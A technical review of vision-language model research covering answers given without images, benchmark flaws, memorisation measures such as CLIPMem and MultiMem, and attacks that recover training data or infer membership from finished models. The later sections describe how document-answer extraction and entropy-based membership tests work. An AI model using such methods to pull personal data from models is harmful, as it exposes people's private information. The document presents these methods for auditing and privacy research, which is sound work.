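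The rates depend on how the researchers measured them. GPT-5 checked only whether each answer mentioned the missing image or showed uncertainty. Every other answer counted as a mirage, even if it described nothing. Asadi and colleagues also tested the models through APIs. Models pointed out missing images more often in the ordinary chat products, but not when the prompt said there was an attachment.

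Newer models behave similarly. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3, in *Detect Before You Leap*. They asked each question with its own image, another image of the same kind, an image of a different kind, and a black image. Their published mirage rates are shares of all four conditions, including the one with the correct image, so they can't exceed 75%. Dividing them by 0.75 gives the share of unsuitable images for which a model answered without expressing doubt.

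| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt to check the image first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |
| Llama 3.2 (11 billion parameters) | 100% | 79% |

The stronger models could usually recognise an unsuitable image, but seldom mentioned it unless the prompt required them to check. For ordinary prompts, though, the judge again looked only for uncertainty, so it could have counted a confident, accurate description of the wrong image as a failure.

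Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, avoided this problem by giving the judge a caption of the image that the model had received. They also trained ten open models to decline when the image was blank or didn't fit the question. The training reduced the models' rate of mirage answers for unsuitable images from between 45% and 88% to between 3% and 18%. Most of the remaining errors involved wrong images of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. The training also made one model wrongly decline to answer for some suitable images, from about 3.5% to 25% of them across four runs that differed only in their random starting conditions.

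### How much accuracy remains

Asadi and colleagues also measured how often models answer correctly without images. They ran Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on three medical and three general benchmarks. They divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them and called the result the mirage score. The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Averages for the individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were towards the top of that range.

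This ratio counts lucky guesses as if they were evidence of something. Suppose a model gets 80% of four-option questions right with images and 60% without. The ratio is 60/80, or 75%. But random choice alone would get 25%, and subtracting that from both scores gives

$$\frac{60 - 25}{80 - 25} = \frac{35}{55} \approx 64\%$$

The correction matters even more for questions with two options. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scored 80% with images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 62.5%. After the correction, its score would be zero.

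Asadi and colleagues published enough figures to apply the same correction to real models on three of their benchmarks. MicroVQA has questions about microscope images, MedXpertQA-MM has medical questions, and MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU. The first two have five options per question and MMMU-Pro has four.

| Model and benchmark | With images | Without images | Ratio | Ratio without chance |
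|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, MicroVQA | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| GPT-5.1, MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| GPT-5.1, MMMU-Pro | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MicroVQA | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MedXpertQA-MM | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MMMU-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

The correction assumes that a model always guesses when it has no answer, so it subtracts too much if the model sometimes refuses to answer. Even after the correction, a good deal of accuracy remains that lucky guesses can't explain.

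The table also conflicts with one of the paper's main claims, that on every benchmark, every model's score without images was larger than its gain from adding them. If that were true, every ratio would be above 50%, but two of Gemini 3 Pro's are below it. The table's scores without images come from the paper's description of how the benchmarks were cleaned, and those runs may have differed from the ones behind the main claim.

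### Does the model ignore images it does receive?

A high score without images doesn't show that a model ignores the images it receives. Two models could both score 80% with images and 60% without, even if one examines every image and the other uses the image only when the text doesn't suggest an answer. Removing the images can't distinguish these models, but changing the images so that the right answers change can, as with the five-legged dogs. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026), a study of medical models and degraded images, similarly notes that a model that keeps answering as an image gets worse may still be using visual evidence.

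There is a theoretical reason to expect that models will rely on images for some questions and hardly at all for others. Ahmed and colleagues compare the best possible model that uses images with the best possible model that ignores them. The difference between their training losses is

$$L_{\text{ignores}} - L_{\text{uses}} = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer A when only the question Q is known, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty when the image V is also known. The difference, I, is the information that the image adds. If a question has two equally likely answers and the image shows which is right, ignoring the image adds 0.69 to the average loss. If the question is how many legs a dog has, and one dog in 100,000 has five, ignoring the image adds only about 0.0001. Training therefore strongly pushes a model to use the image in the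 first case but barely does so in the second.

They also found large differences between kinds of question. Across ten domains, from X-rays to scanned documents, images raised the accuracy of commercial models by 1.2 to 77.3 points.

Their second theoretical point is that ordinary training data contain no questions with missing or mismatched images, so the loss does not constrain how a model responds to them. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model answers as if it had received the most likely image. This would explain the detailed descriptions, but it is an assumption in their theory rather than a result.

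### Cleaning the benchmarks

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean for comparing models on questions that require the image. The tester first runs every model on the benchmark without images, then removes each question that at least one model answered correctly. The tester can also train a text-only model on the removed questions, together with the benchmark's training set if it has one, and remove any other questions that model can answer. The tester then compares the original models, with images, on the remaining questions.

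They applied it without the optional step to GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models. It removed 77.0% of the questions in MicroVQA, 74.3% in MedXpertQA-MM and 75.3% in MMMU-Pro, and changed the models' ranking on two of the three benchmarks.

Lucky guesses could account for many of the questions that B-Clean removes. If three models guessed at random and independently, at least one of them would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of five-option questions and on 58% of four-option ones. B-Clean would then discard about half of a benchmark even if every question required the image. Running each model several times, shuffling the options each time, would help separate lucky guesses from questions that models can reliably answer without the image.

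GPT-5.1 still got 67.1% of the remaining MMMU-Pro questions right with images, and Gemini 3 Pro got 72.8%. No model had answered any of these questions correctly without images, so the images must have made a large difference. This is good evidence that the models use images on that benchmark.

On MicroVQA, in contrast, accuracy with images fell to between 15.4% and 23.2%, about the level of guessing. The models may not read microscope images well enough to answer these questions. But the procedure also raises the share of the hardest questions and of questions with a wrong answer in the key, since models seldom give that wrong answer without the image. The low scores therefore can't show how well the models read microscope images in general.

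### Looking inside the model

A model's internal state might show whether it used its image, even if its outputs can't. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) examined two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, as the models answered questions with images present. The researchers needed examples in which the model had ignored the image. Nobody can observe this directly, so they used the model's response to the same question without the image as a proxy. They labelled the original answer "mirage-like" if this response gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said it couldn't answer.

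Next, they trained linear probes to predict the label from the activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes its input. To keep the probes from relying on a question's topic, they paired two wordings of the same question about the same image, one that led to a mirage-like answer and one that didn't. Probes trained on these pairs and applied to the models' main internal pathway were right 57% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. Guessing would give 50%, and a simple classifier that used only the words of the answers got 45% to 67%. The activations therefore seem to contain some information about the label beyond the wording of the answers.

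Probes given the difference between the activations with and without the image did much better, reaching 97% on VQA-RAD. Some of this success may come from how the label is defined, since it depends on how similar the model's two answers are.

The label is also weak evidence that the model ignored the image. A model can predict from the text alone that an ordinary dog has four legs, and it will give the same answer with the picture even if it uses the picture to check the count. Ben-Levi and colleagues call the label a proxy and their evidence correlational.

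They also propose that in some mirages the model answers from patterns in text, while in others it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. Their main evidence is that probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where the text gives little help. They measured this help as the change in the logarithm of the right answer's probability when the actual question replaces a bare "What is the answer?". For Ovis, the average change was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, making the right answer about 3.3 times as likely, and −0.41 on VQA-RAD, making it about a third less likely.

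This shows that the benchmarks differ, but not that a false image exists inside the model. A direct test would alter the supposed false image and check whether the answer changes accordingly. Ben-Levi and colleagues leave such experiments to future work and describe the two kinds as a hypothesis.

### Knowledge, cues and leaked questions

A model can answer correctly without the image because the benchmark is flawed or because it made a reasonable inference. For example, a question about an X-ray may mention the patient's age and symptoms, and a doctor would also consider some diagnoses more likely than others before looking at the image. Using that knowledge is legitimate, though it makes the question a poor test of vision. But a model that learns cues found only in the benchmark gains nothing it can use elsewhere.

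Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured such cues in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They divided a benchmark's questions into five parts, trained a text-only model on the questions and answers from four, and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until each part had been used for testing. The model should score higher if the answers follow patterns that recur across the benchmark.

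On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding from video, the score rose from 24.7% to 42.7%. More than half of its counting questions have the answer "2". In another benchmark, CV-Bench, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that involve them. On MMMU, the same training made almost no difference, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without images. To answer those, GPT-4o must have relied mostly on what it had learned before the test.

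Such cues can make training look more successful than it was. When Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions similar to those in VSI-Bench, its score rose by 20.4 points with video and 18.8 without, so most of the improvement didn't require vision. They then removed the 54% of questions that were easiest to exploit, and the gap between the fine-tuned model's scores with and without video widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4. A similar random-removal control would make B-Clean's results easier to interpret.

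The most striking result in *Mirage* also seems to come from cues. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Alibaba released the original model about nine months before the benchmark appeared, so its earlier training data is unlikely to have included the test questions.

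The result shows that ReXVQA's questions contain strong patterns, but it is weak evidence about the radiologists' skill, because they hadn't studied 100,000 questions from the same source. It also doesn't show that the leading models used these patterns. If those models had learned the patterns as well as the small model did, they should have scored at least as high as it did.

In another experiment, GPT-5.1's accuracy without images fell on all three benchmarks when the prompt said that the image had been removed and told the model to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse with this prompt in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model has two modes and exploits hidden patterns only in the one where it behaves as if an image were present. But they tested only one model, and the instruction may simply have made it more cautious. Either way, benchmark designers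 who use such a prompt to find questions that need no image will miss some.

Contamination is the hardest source to isolate. Without images, Gemini 3 Pro did better on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the benchmark. The name may have helped it to recall test questions, or only to match the benchmark's usual style. The method of Brown and colleagues can't separate contamination from knowledge either, because a model that had memorised MMMU's questions and one that knew the subjects would both do well without further training.

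New questions about the same facts, written after a model's training has ended, can help to distinguish knowledge from memorisation. A model that knows the subject should do about as well on them as on the old questions, while one that memorised the old questions should do worse. The new questions would need to be as difficult as the old ones, with wording that helps the model as much, and they would have to stay private.

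## Measuring memorisation by training with and without an item

A model that scores lower on newly written questions than on old ones may have memorised the old ones. To measure how much a model memorised an item, researchers compare it with a reference model, which they train in the same way but without that item.

Measuring memorisation this way requires a reference model that never trained on the photo, because a model can name an object in a training photo without having stored the photo. *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models* (Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri, 2024) gives the example of a black swan on water. If a model predicts the swan from the water alone, it may have retained something about this photo, or most of the photos of water in its training data may include black swans. If the reference model also predicts a swan, the general pattern was enough to produce the prediction.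 If it doesn't, the first model's prediction probably depended on having trained on the photo.

### The leave-one-out definition

Feldman, who argued that fitting rare examples can improve accuracy, based his definition of memorisation on this comparison:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(S)}\left[f(x_i) = y_i\right] - \Pr_{g \sim A(S \setminus i)}\left[g(x_i) = y_i\right]$$

Here S is the training set, and i is one of its items, with input x_i and label y_i. A is the training procedure, f is a model trained on the whole set, and g is a reference model trained without item i. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the data, so each term is the share of training runs that produce a model that outputs y_i when given x_i.

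Suppose 95% of the models trained with a photo of a mallard label it correctly, and 93% of those trained without it do. The memorisation score is the difference, 0.02. For the only photo of a rare duck, the figures might be 95% and 10%, which gives a score of 0.85. Accuracy is the same for both photos when they are in the training data, so it isn't enough to show which one the models memorised more.

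Measuring 5,000 items one at a time would take at least 5,000 reference models. Researchers therefore withhold thousands of items at once, and train one model with them and a reference model without them. This makes a single item's score less exact. If the group includes two nearly identical photos, the reference model lacks both, and each photo's score reflects the effect of both. The two models also differ by chance, and these differences largely cancel out in an average over thousands of items but not in the score of one photo.

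### Objects that the caption leaves out

*Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (2023) introduced a test of this kind for image-only models. The test checks whether a model's embedding of a training photo's background reveals the object in the foreground.

CLIP's training photos usually contain many objects, and CLIP produces no text with which to describe them. Jayaraman and colleagues therefore tested which pictures it retrieves. They trained two CLIP models on separate sets of image-caption pairs, then did the following for pairs from the first model's set:

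1. They embedded the caption with both models.
2. For each model, they found the closest pictures in a third collection, which neither model had trained on.
3. They ran an object detector on these pictures and checked how many of the objects in the original photo appeared in them.

One COCO caption reads "Several kitchen workers making dishes in commercial kitchen". The detector found 16 kinds of object in the photo, including aprons, pots, a belt and a soda can. Suppose the first model retrieves pictures with 12 of these and the reference model retrieves pictures with eight. Both probably find aprons and pots, because most kitchens have them. The four extra objects suggest that the first model retained something about this photo. Jayaraman and colleagues call this déjà vu memorisation.

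They trained on sets of 1 million to 50 million pairs and found less memorisation with larger sets. To summarise the results, they took the percentage of items on which the first model's retrieved objects matched the photo more precisely than the reference model's, and subtracted the percentage on which the reference model's matched more precisely. Without memorisation, the difference should be zero. With 10 million pairs, it was 9.1 percentage points.

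The effect was very uneven. When the researchers ranked captions by their closeness to a retrieved picture, the models' precision or recall could differ by more than 30 points for the top ten captions. This ranking doesn't depend on which objects the first model got right, so it doesn't simply select lucky matches, but ten captions are a small sample.

The training conditions probably increased memorisation. The models made 200 passes through their data, compared with OpenCLIP's standard 32. After 20 passes, memorisation was lower but still present. The researchers also removed duplicates, which are common in web data. A photo in both training sets would have made memorisation look smaller, and a training photo in the third collection would have made it look larger.

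### CLIPMem and alignment

The déjà vu test depends on an object detector and a suitable public collection of images, and it ignores everything in a picture except its objects. CLIPMem, introduced by Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, needs no detector. It measures how well a model matches an image I with its caption T, compared with unrelated images i and captions t:

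$$\text{align}(f) = s_f(I,T) - \text{average } s_f(I,t) - \text{average } s_f(i,T)$$

$$\text{CLIPMem} = \text{align}(f) - \text{align}(g)$$

Suppose f, which trained on the pair, gives it a cosine similarity of 0.70 and gives unrelated pairs 0.10 on average. Its alignment is 0.70 − 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.50. If g, which did not train on the pair, gives it 0.35 and unrelated pairs 0.10, its alignment is 0.35 − 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.15. The CLIPMem score is then 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35. An easy pair, such as a clear photo of a pizza captioned "a pizza", would have high alignment in both models and a score near zero.

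Because the formula subtracts two averages from one similarity, raising every similarity by the same amount lowers the alignment. If every similarity in the reference model were 0.10 higher, its alignment would fall to 0.45 − 0.20 − 0.20 = 0.05, though it would rank all the pairs the same way. The results include a check for such an offset, which would have shifted the scores of all items equally. Items that only f had trained on scored much higher than items that both models or neither had trained on, which scored about the same as each other.

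The researchers also rescaled the published scores, dividing each raw difference by the distance between the highest and lowest in the dataset. If that distance is 0.80, a raw difference of 0.35 becomes 0.44. If a single extreme item widens the distance to 0.90, the same raw difference becomes 0.39. Small changes in the published averages may therefore have little to do with how much a model memorised.

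For the main experiment, both models trained on 65,000 COCO pictures. The first model also trained on 5,000 candidates, while the reference model trained on 5,000 other pictures. The candidates scored 0.438 on average. In a second run, the researchers shuffled the captions of 500 candidates. Those 500 candidates averaged 0.586, while the rest averaged 0.440.

The highest-scoring items in the unshuffled data included vague or useless captions, such as "A person is taken in this very picture" and "I am unable to see an image above". The lowest-scoring items included a photo of a street sign whose caption quoted the sign. This makes sense because nothing general that a model learns about images would lead it to match a photo with "I am unable to see an image above", so it can only learn that pair as a special case.

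Memorisation doesn't require repetition. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues also trained a model on 7 million image-caption pairs from Flickr, using each pair only once. The most memorised captions were again uninformative, such as "Day Four set here. Entire Japan collection here." The average score was 0.425, surprisingly close to the 0.438 after 100 passes through COCO, though the rescaling may hide a larger difference.

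### Sound and video

*MultiMem* (Wang, Boenisch and colleagues, 2026) extended the measure to models with more than two modalities. The new measure adds up the similarities between all pairs of an item's modalities, of which there are six for an item with audio, video, an image and text. It then subtracts similarities to unrelated items and compares the result with the same score from a reference model.

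The most memorised item in a model of video and text was a completely dark video with a caption about a man discussing hydroponic fluid pressure. In a model that also received sound, it dropped to 36th, because the man mentions fluid pressure in the recording, which matches the caption. The second most memorised item in the model with sound had little connection between its video, soundtrack and title: it showed two animated characters, with two male-sounding voices and the title "a character hunting for love".

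The researchers argue that all modalities must be measured together, not just in pairs. Their averages show only that measuring a single pair misses the others. In a model of audio, images and text, the three pairs scored 0.222, 0.227 and 0.214, and the joint score was 0.332, which is half their sum. The same holds, to within rounding, for all seven variants of this model in which they added noise to one or more modalities. The joint average therefore adds no information to the three pair averages. It also depends on the number of pairs, so scores for models with different numbers of modalities aren't comparable.

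A comparison between two models with the same four modalities is safer. One learned to match every modality with every other, while the other followed ImageBind's method, in which the other three encoders adapt to a frozen image encoder. The ImageBind-style model had a higher memorisation score (0.571, compared with 0.488). It also ranked the right text among its top five results less often when searching with sound, video and an image together (36.5% of the time, compared with 48.2%).

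That retrieval test favours the first model, which trained directly on sound-text and video-text pairs. Both models also trained on only about 8,000 video clips. The ImageBind-style model's text encoder started from random values, while the original ImageBind used OpenCLIP's text encoder. The result is a reason to measure memorisation in ImageBind, but it doesn't show how much ImageBind memorised.

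### Which modality is responsible

Both studies name text as the main source of memorisation, but neither has strong evidence. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues tested CLIP's encoders separately, by comparing how close together each one places altered versions of the same input with how close the reference model's encoder places them. The text encoder scored 0.209 and the image encoder 0.168. The alterations were different captions by different people for text and different crops of one photo for images, so the two scores may not be on the same scale. (The paper later gives 0.209 as the image encoder's score, so one of the figures may be a slip.)

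Using five captions per image instead of one lowered the CLIPMem score from 0.438 to 0.423, and using five generated images with one caption lowered it almost as much, to 0.424.

In the model of audio, images and text, adding noise to the text alone lowered memorisation more than adding it to the audio or images alone, which is better evidence for the role of text. For all four modalities, Wang, Boenisch and colleagues give the order text, video, images, audio. However, when they scored each encoder of their four-modality model separately, images came slightly ahead of video, and all four scores were between 0.244 and 0.267. Their main finding is that items score highest when their modalities don't match, whichever modality causes the mismatch.

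### Rare items or bad captions?

If Feldman's argument is right, memorising rare but valid examples is useful, but memorising mislabelled ones is not. The high memorisation scores for items with bad captions therefore suggest that much of CLIP's memorisation is useless. To test this, Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues removed the most memorised items, retrained the model, and measured how well a linear probe could classify ImageNet pictures from its embeddings.

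Removing up to 100 of the most memorised COCO items raised accuracy sharply. Removing more then reduced it, and somewhere between 400 and 800 items the model became less accurate than one trained without the same number of randomly chosen items. One suggested explanation is that the first items removed were mostly badly captioned, while later ones were rare but valid. On 75,000 pairs from CC3M, a collection of web images, the turning point came later, between 1,600 and 3,200 items. That would fit the explanation if web captions are worse than the ones people wrote specially for COCO.

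They checked the explanation with an image classifier, deliberately mislabelling 200 of its training pictures. Accuracy peaked after they had removed roughly the 200 most memorised pictures. So the most memorised pictures seem to be mostly errors, with useful rare cases ranked lower.

This is still indirect evidence for Feldman's argument, because the probe measured accuracy on ImageNet as a whole, not on new examples of the rare kinds.

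### Reducing memorisation

Reducing memorisation slightly lowered accuracy in the déjà vu study, although it should not have to if the most memorised items are mostly errors. Jayaraman and colleagues hid a random 30% of the words in each caption during training, which cut their measure of memorisation from 9.1 to 3.4 points and lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 25.2% to 24.1%.

Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues got better results by adding a small amount of random noise to the caption embeddings, which lowered the CLIPMem score from 0.438 to 0.417 and raised the probe's accuracy from 63.1% to 65.3%. Much stronger noise raised memorisation to 0.504 and lowered accuracy to 51.9%. A model that can't learn the general connection between captions and images has to rely more on individual pairs.

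Wang, Boenisch and colleagues added noise only to the 5% of items with the highest MultiMem scores, starting late in training. They repeated this with items chosen in other ways, to check that the benefit didn't come from noise in general. The last column shows how often the right text was among the top five results for a sound and an image.

| Items that received noise | Memorisation | Retrieval |
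|---|---|---|
| None | 0.332 | 36.9% |
| Random | 0.329 | 37.2% |
| Least memorised | 0.338 | 36.1% |
| Highest training loss | 0.280 | 39.9% |
| Most memorised | 0.262 | 43.3% |

Choosing items by training loss gave about half the gain in retrieval, but it needs no reference model, so it may be more practical for large models.

The researchers report that their procedure reduced memorisation by up to 20% and improved retrieval by up to 8%, but the figures for their best case differ slightly. When they repeated the procedure three times during training, memorisation fell by 25%, to 0.250, and retrieval rose by 7.3 percentage points, to 44.2%. This was the best of several schedules they compared, so a new model might gain somewhat less. The dataset was also unusual. It had about 7,000 recordings of city noises for training, and its "images" were spectrograms of the same recordings.

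### Facts about invented people

CLIPMem and MultiMem measure how strongly a model links the parts of one training item. For privacy, it also matters whether a written question can draw out a fact that the model learned from photographs. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (Wen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 invented people. No earlier training data could contain these people, so the researchers didn't need a reference model to rule out prior knowledge.

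Each person had a name, a three-digit favourite number, and 100 generated portraits and 100 written descriptions for training. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open model from Google, to name the people from either the portraits or the descriptions, and tested it with a new portrait and a new description of each person. The "item" here is a whole person, because removing one portrait out of 100 would probably change little, while removing all the material about someone would leave the model with no way to know the name.

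In the experiment below, the 4-billion-parameter model also learned which favourite number belongs to which name.

| Learned people from | Name from description | Name from portrait | Number from name | Number from description | Number from portrait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 100% | 36% | 99% | 11% | 5% |
| Portraits | 64% | 100% | 99% | 27% | 65% |

Names learned in one modality carried over to the other, but more often from portraits to descriptions than the reverse. Across three versions of the experiment, a model that learned from portraits could name 62% to 68% of the people from a description, while one that learned from descriptions could name only 35% or 36% from a portrait. Some of these answers may be informed guesses, because the researchers chose names to fit each person's gender and one of eight backgrounds. A model that knew the names and used only these two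 clues would be right about 16% of the time.

Larger versions of Gemma, with 12 and 27 billion parameters, were more accurate in both modalities, but the proportion that carried over hardly changed. More varied portraits or descriptions also raised accuracy without improving this proportion. Additional training on captioned portraits of other invented people did improve it, but training on ordinary captioned photographs from COCO did not.

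The last two columns show that a model that can recall two facts can't always combine them. The model trained on descriptions recalled every name and almost every number, but when given a description, it produced the right number only 11% of the time. The models in the crow experiment by Xu and colleagues combined two links, but they had learned one of them from a vast amount of text, while each favourite number was an isolated fact.

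Wen and colleagues then tried to remove the names from the models. Standard methods damaged the models too much, so they retrained them to give different names for the same people and measured how often they still gave the original ones. When the retraining used the modality in which a model had first learned the names, recall fell by similar proportions for portraits and descriptions. When a model had learned from portraits and was retrained on descriptions, it lost the names for descriptions but kept most of them for portraits. When a model had learned from descriptions and was retrained on portraits, recall fell less for descriptions than for portraits. A company that removes someone's name from a model using text alone could therefore leave the model able to identify that person in a photograph. However, replacing a name with a wrong one is only a substitute for deleting it, and other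 methods might behave differently.

Models can also retain details that their task doesn't require. In a final experiment, the researchers printed each person's favourite number on the portrait and trained the model only to give the name. They then gave it portraits with either the right number or another person's. After 100 passes, the model's loss distinguished the right number from a wrong one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Asking the model for the number almost never worked, so a failed request doesn't prove that a model retained nothing.

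### Applying this to larger models

In the MultiMem study, replacing the encoders with larger ones raised memorisation from 0.332 to 0.382, while using only a quarter of the data raised it to 0.389. Today's leading models are much larger than any in these studies, which would increase memorisation, but they also train on far more data, which would reduce it. Experiments with a few thousand recordings can't show which effect would be larger.

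The experiments also cover only some model designs and training stages. The déjà vu test, CLIPMem and MultiMem apply to contrastive encoders, which make up only part of a model like LLaVA. Wen and colleagues tested a model that writes text, but they measured what it retained from fine-tuning on 100 people, not from its original training.

The main obstacle to this method is the expense of training. Training one of the CLIP models in the déjà vu study on 50 million pairs took about ten days on 256 processors, and each comparison needs two models. OpenAI trained the original CLIP on eight times as many pairs. Outsiders have neither the data nor the computing power to retrain the current leading models, and a developer would have to repeat one of its most expensive projects. A developer could estimate average memorisation more cheaply by leaving a random sample out of a single training run and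 comparing the model's scores on that sample with its scores on similar items it was trained on. This wouldn't reveal which individual items the model had memorised.

Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently*, replaced the second large model with methods that need less compute. For CLIP, they used an existing text model to estimate which objects a caption would normally suggest. For image-only models, they trained a simple classifier to guess the foreground object from the background. This let them test published open models, which memorised less than similar models trained on smaller parts of the data.

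Their averages agreed well with those from the two-model test, but their results for individual photos did not. They compared six reference models for images, three of them trained in the compute-intensive way, and any two agreed on whether the object could be guessed from the background for only about 40% of the photos. A photo could therefore count as memorised with one reference model and not with another. The method can estimate how much a model memorises overall, but its results are weak evidence that a model has memorised a particular person's photo.

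## Attempts to recover training data from finished models

Someone who wants to know whether a model has kept their data usually can't retrain it without that data, so they have to test the finished model. They can attempt extraction, which recovers the content of a training item, such as a name on a scanned letter, or membership inference, which only tries to determine whether an item was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced membership inference, using hospital discharge records among other data. To check how reliable the results are, researchers need models whose training data they know, so most of the evidence comes from small or open models.

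### Documents with the answer removed

In *Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models*, Pinto, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2024) studied models that answer questions about scanned documents. They fine-tuned Donut, Pix2Struct and PaLI-3 on roughly 40,000 questions about letters, reports, tickets and similar documents. They then covered the answer in each image with a blank box and asked the same question again. A model might, for example, still give a ticket's serial number correctly when the number was hidden.

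A model can infer some missing answers, such as a page number from the layout or the meaning of an acronym from general knowledge. Pinto and colleagues therefore checked about 5,400 randomly chosen answers by hand and discarded those that were still visible or easy to infer, which left 4,654. They also trained a reference model of each kind without these items. They counted an answer as memorised only if the original model gave it and the reference model did not.

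By this count, Donut had memorised 63 of the 4,654 answers (1.4%) when it trained on images at the highest resolution. As the resolution fell, the number rose to 109, 168 and then 756 (16%). A model that can't read blurry text can still lower its training loss by memorising the answers.

Some of the memorised answers were personal data, mostly people's names, travel destinations and the serial numbers of tickets or products. Donut and Pix2Struct produced some that had appeared only once in the training data. Personal data made up only part of Donut's 63 answers at the highest resolution, so the rate for personal data was below 1.4%. PaLI-3, the largest system at 5 billion parameters, produced no personal data at its highest resolution. Its broader earlier training may have made it rely less on memorisation, but it differs from the other two in too many ways for this result to show that larger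 models are safer.

Two training runs also differ by chance, so an answer could look memorised by accident. To check this, the researchers trained 50 more models for each of two systems and included each item in the training data of 25 of those 50. Models that had not trained on an item almost never gave the answers classed as memorised. Models that had trained on it gave some of those answers nearly every time and others only occasionally.

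The training question was more useful than the document image for recovering answers. When the researchers paired a training question with an unrelated document, Donut still gave four of the original answers and Pix2Struct gave 21. They recovered nothing when they paired a training document with an unrelated question.

Training the models to decline to answer was the countermeasure that worked. Pinto and colleagues added copies of the documents to the training data with the answer covered and "answer not present" as the correct response. This left two recoverable answers in Donut and none in the other systems, and raised scores on ordinary questions by 1.2 to 3.4 points. Rewording users' questions or adding random characters to them left 25 to 40 recoverable answers in Donut and Pix2Struct, and lowered scores. Pinto and colleagues caution that more sophisticated questioning might get around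 the training. The response "answer not present" could also reveal that a document was in the training data.

### Testing whether an image was in the training data

A membership test scores each item, and researchers often summarise its performance by the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen training item scores higher than a randomly chosen item from outside the training data. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

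The share of training items a test finds (the true positive rate) at a given rate of false alarms (the false positive rate) matters more for a single photo. Suppose a photographer has 1,000 pictures, 10 of which were in a model's training data. A test with a true positive rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 5% would flag two of those 10 and about 50 of the other 990, so a flagged picture would have about a 4% chance of having been in the training data.

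Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the first set of such tests for models like LLaVA in *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models*. They reasoned that a model should be more certain of its words when it describes an image it has trained on. They measured uncertainty with the Rényi entropy of the probabilities $p_j$ that the model gives to the possible next words:

$$H_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log \sum_j p_j^{\alpha}$$

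With α = 0.5, two possible words with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.47, while two equally likely words give 0.69. The test averages the entropy over all the words, or over those where the model was least certain, and treats a low average as a sign that the example was in the training data.

Li and colleagues built one test set from 300 COCO photographs that LLaVA-1.5 had trained on and 300 photographs uploaded to Flickr in 2024, after the model's release. The best version of their score had an AUC of 0.743. A second set paired training images from the web with images that DALL-E 2 generated from the same captions. On GPT-4, the method had AUCs of 0.630 on the first set and 0.815 on the second.

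The GPT-4 result is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues write that GPT-4 probably had not seen the "member" images of either set. If so, the AUC of 0.815 couldn't reflect membership. They may have meant the non-member images, but outsiders can't check which images GPT-4 trained on.

### Comparing old data with new

The main objection to such tests is that the two groups of images differ in ways unrelated to the model. Photographs from 2024 show different things from the photographs collected for COCO a decade earlier, so a test could succeed by detecting a picture's age.

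*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) demonstrated the problem on eight published test sets, mostly of text. Simple classifiers that used no output from the model being tested beat the best reported membership test on all eight. On a set of old and new Wikipedia articles, the classifier found 94.7% of the members at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 43.2% for the best membership test. Even texts from one month apart differed detectably. Scientific articles from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a label used in submissions to a conference with a March deadline.

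Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) extended the criticism to images in *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models*. They trained a small image classifier on half of each of Li's test sets and tested it on the other half. The table compares the classifier with one version of Li's score on LLaVA-1.5, with true positive rates measured at a false positive rate of 5%.

| Images compared | Li's score: AUC | Li's score: true positives | Image classifier: AUC | Image classifier: true positives |
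|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO and Flickr from 2024 | 0.666 | 18.7% | 0.991 | 97.4% |
| Web images and DALL-E pictures | 0.718 | 14.3% | 0.874 | 49.1% |
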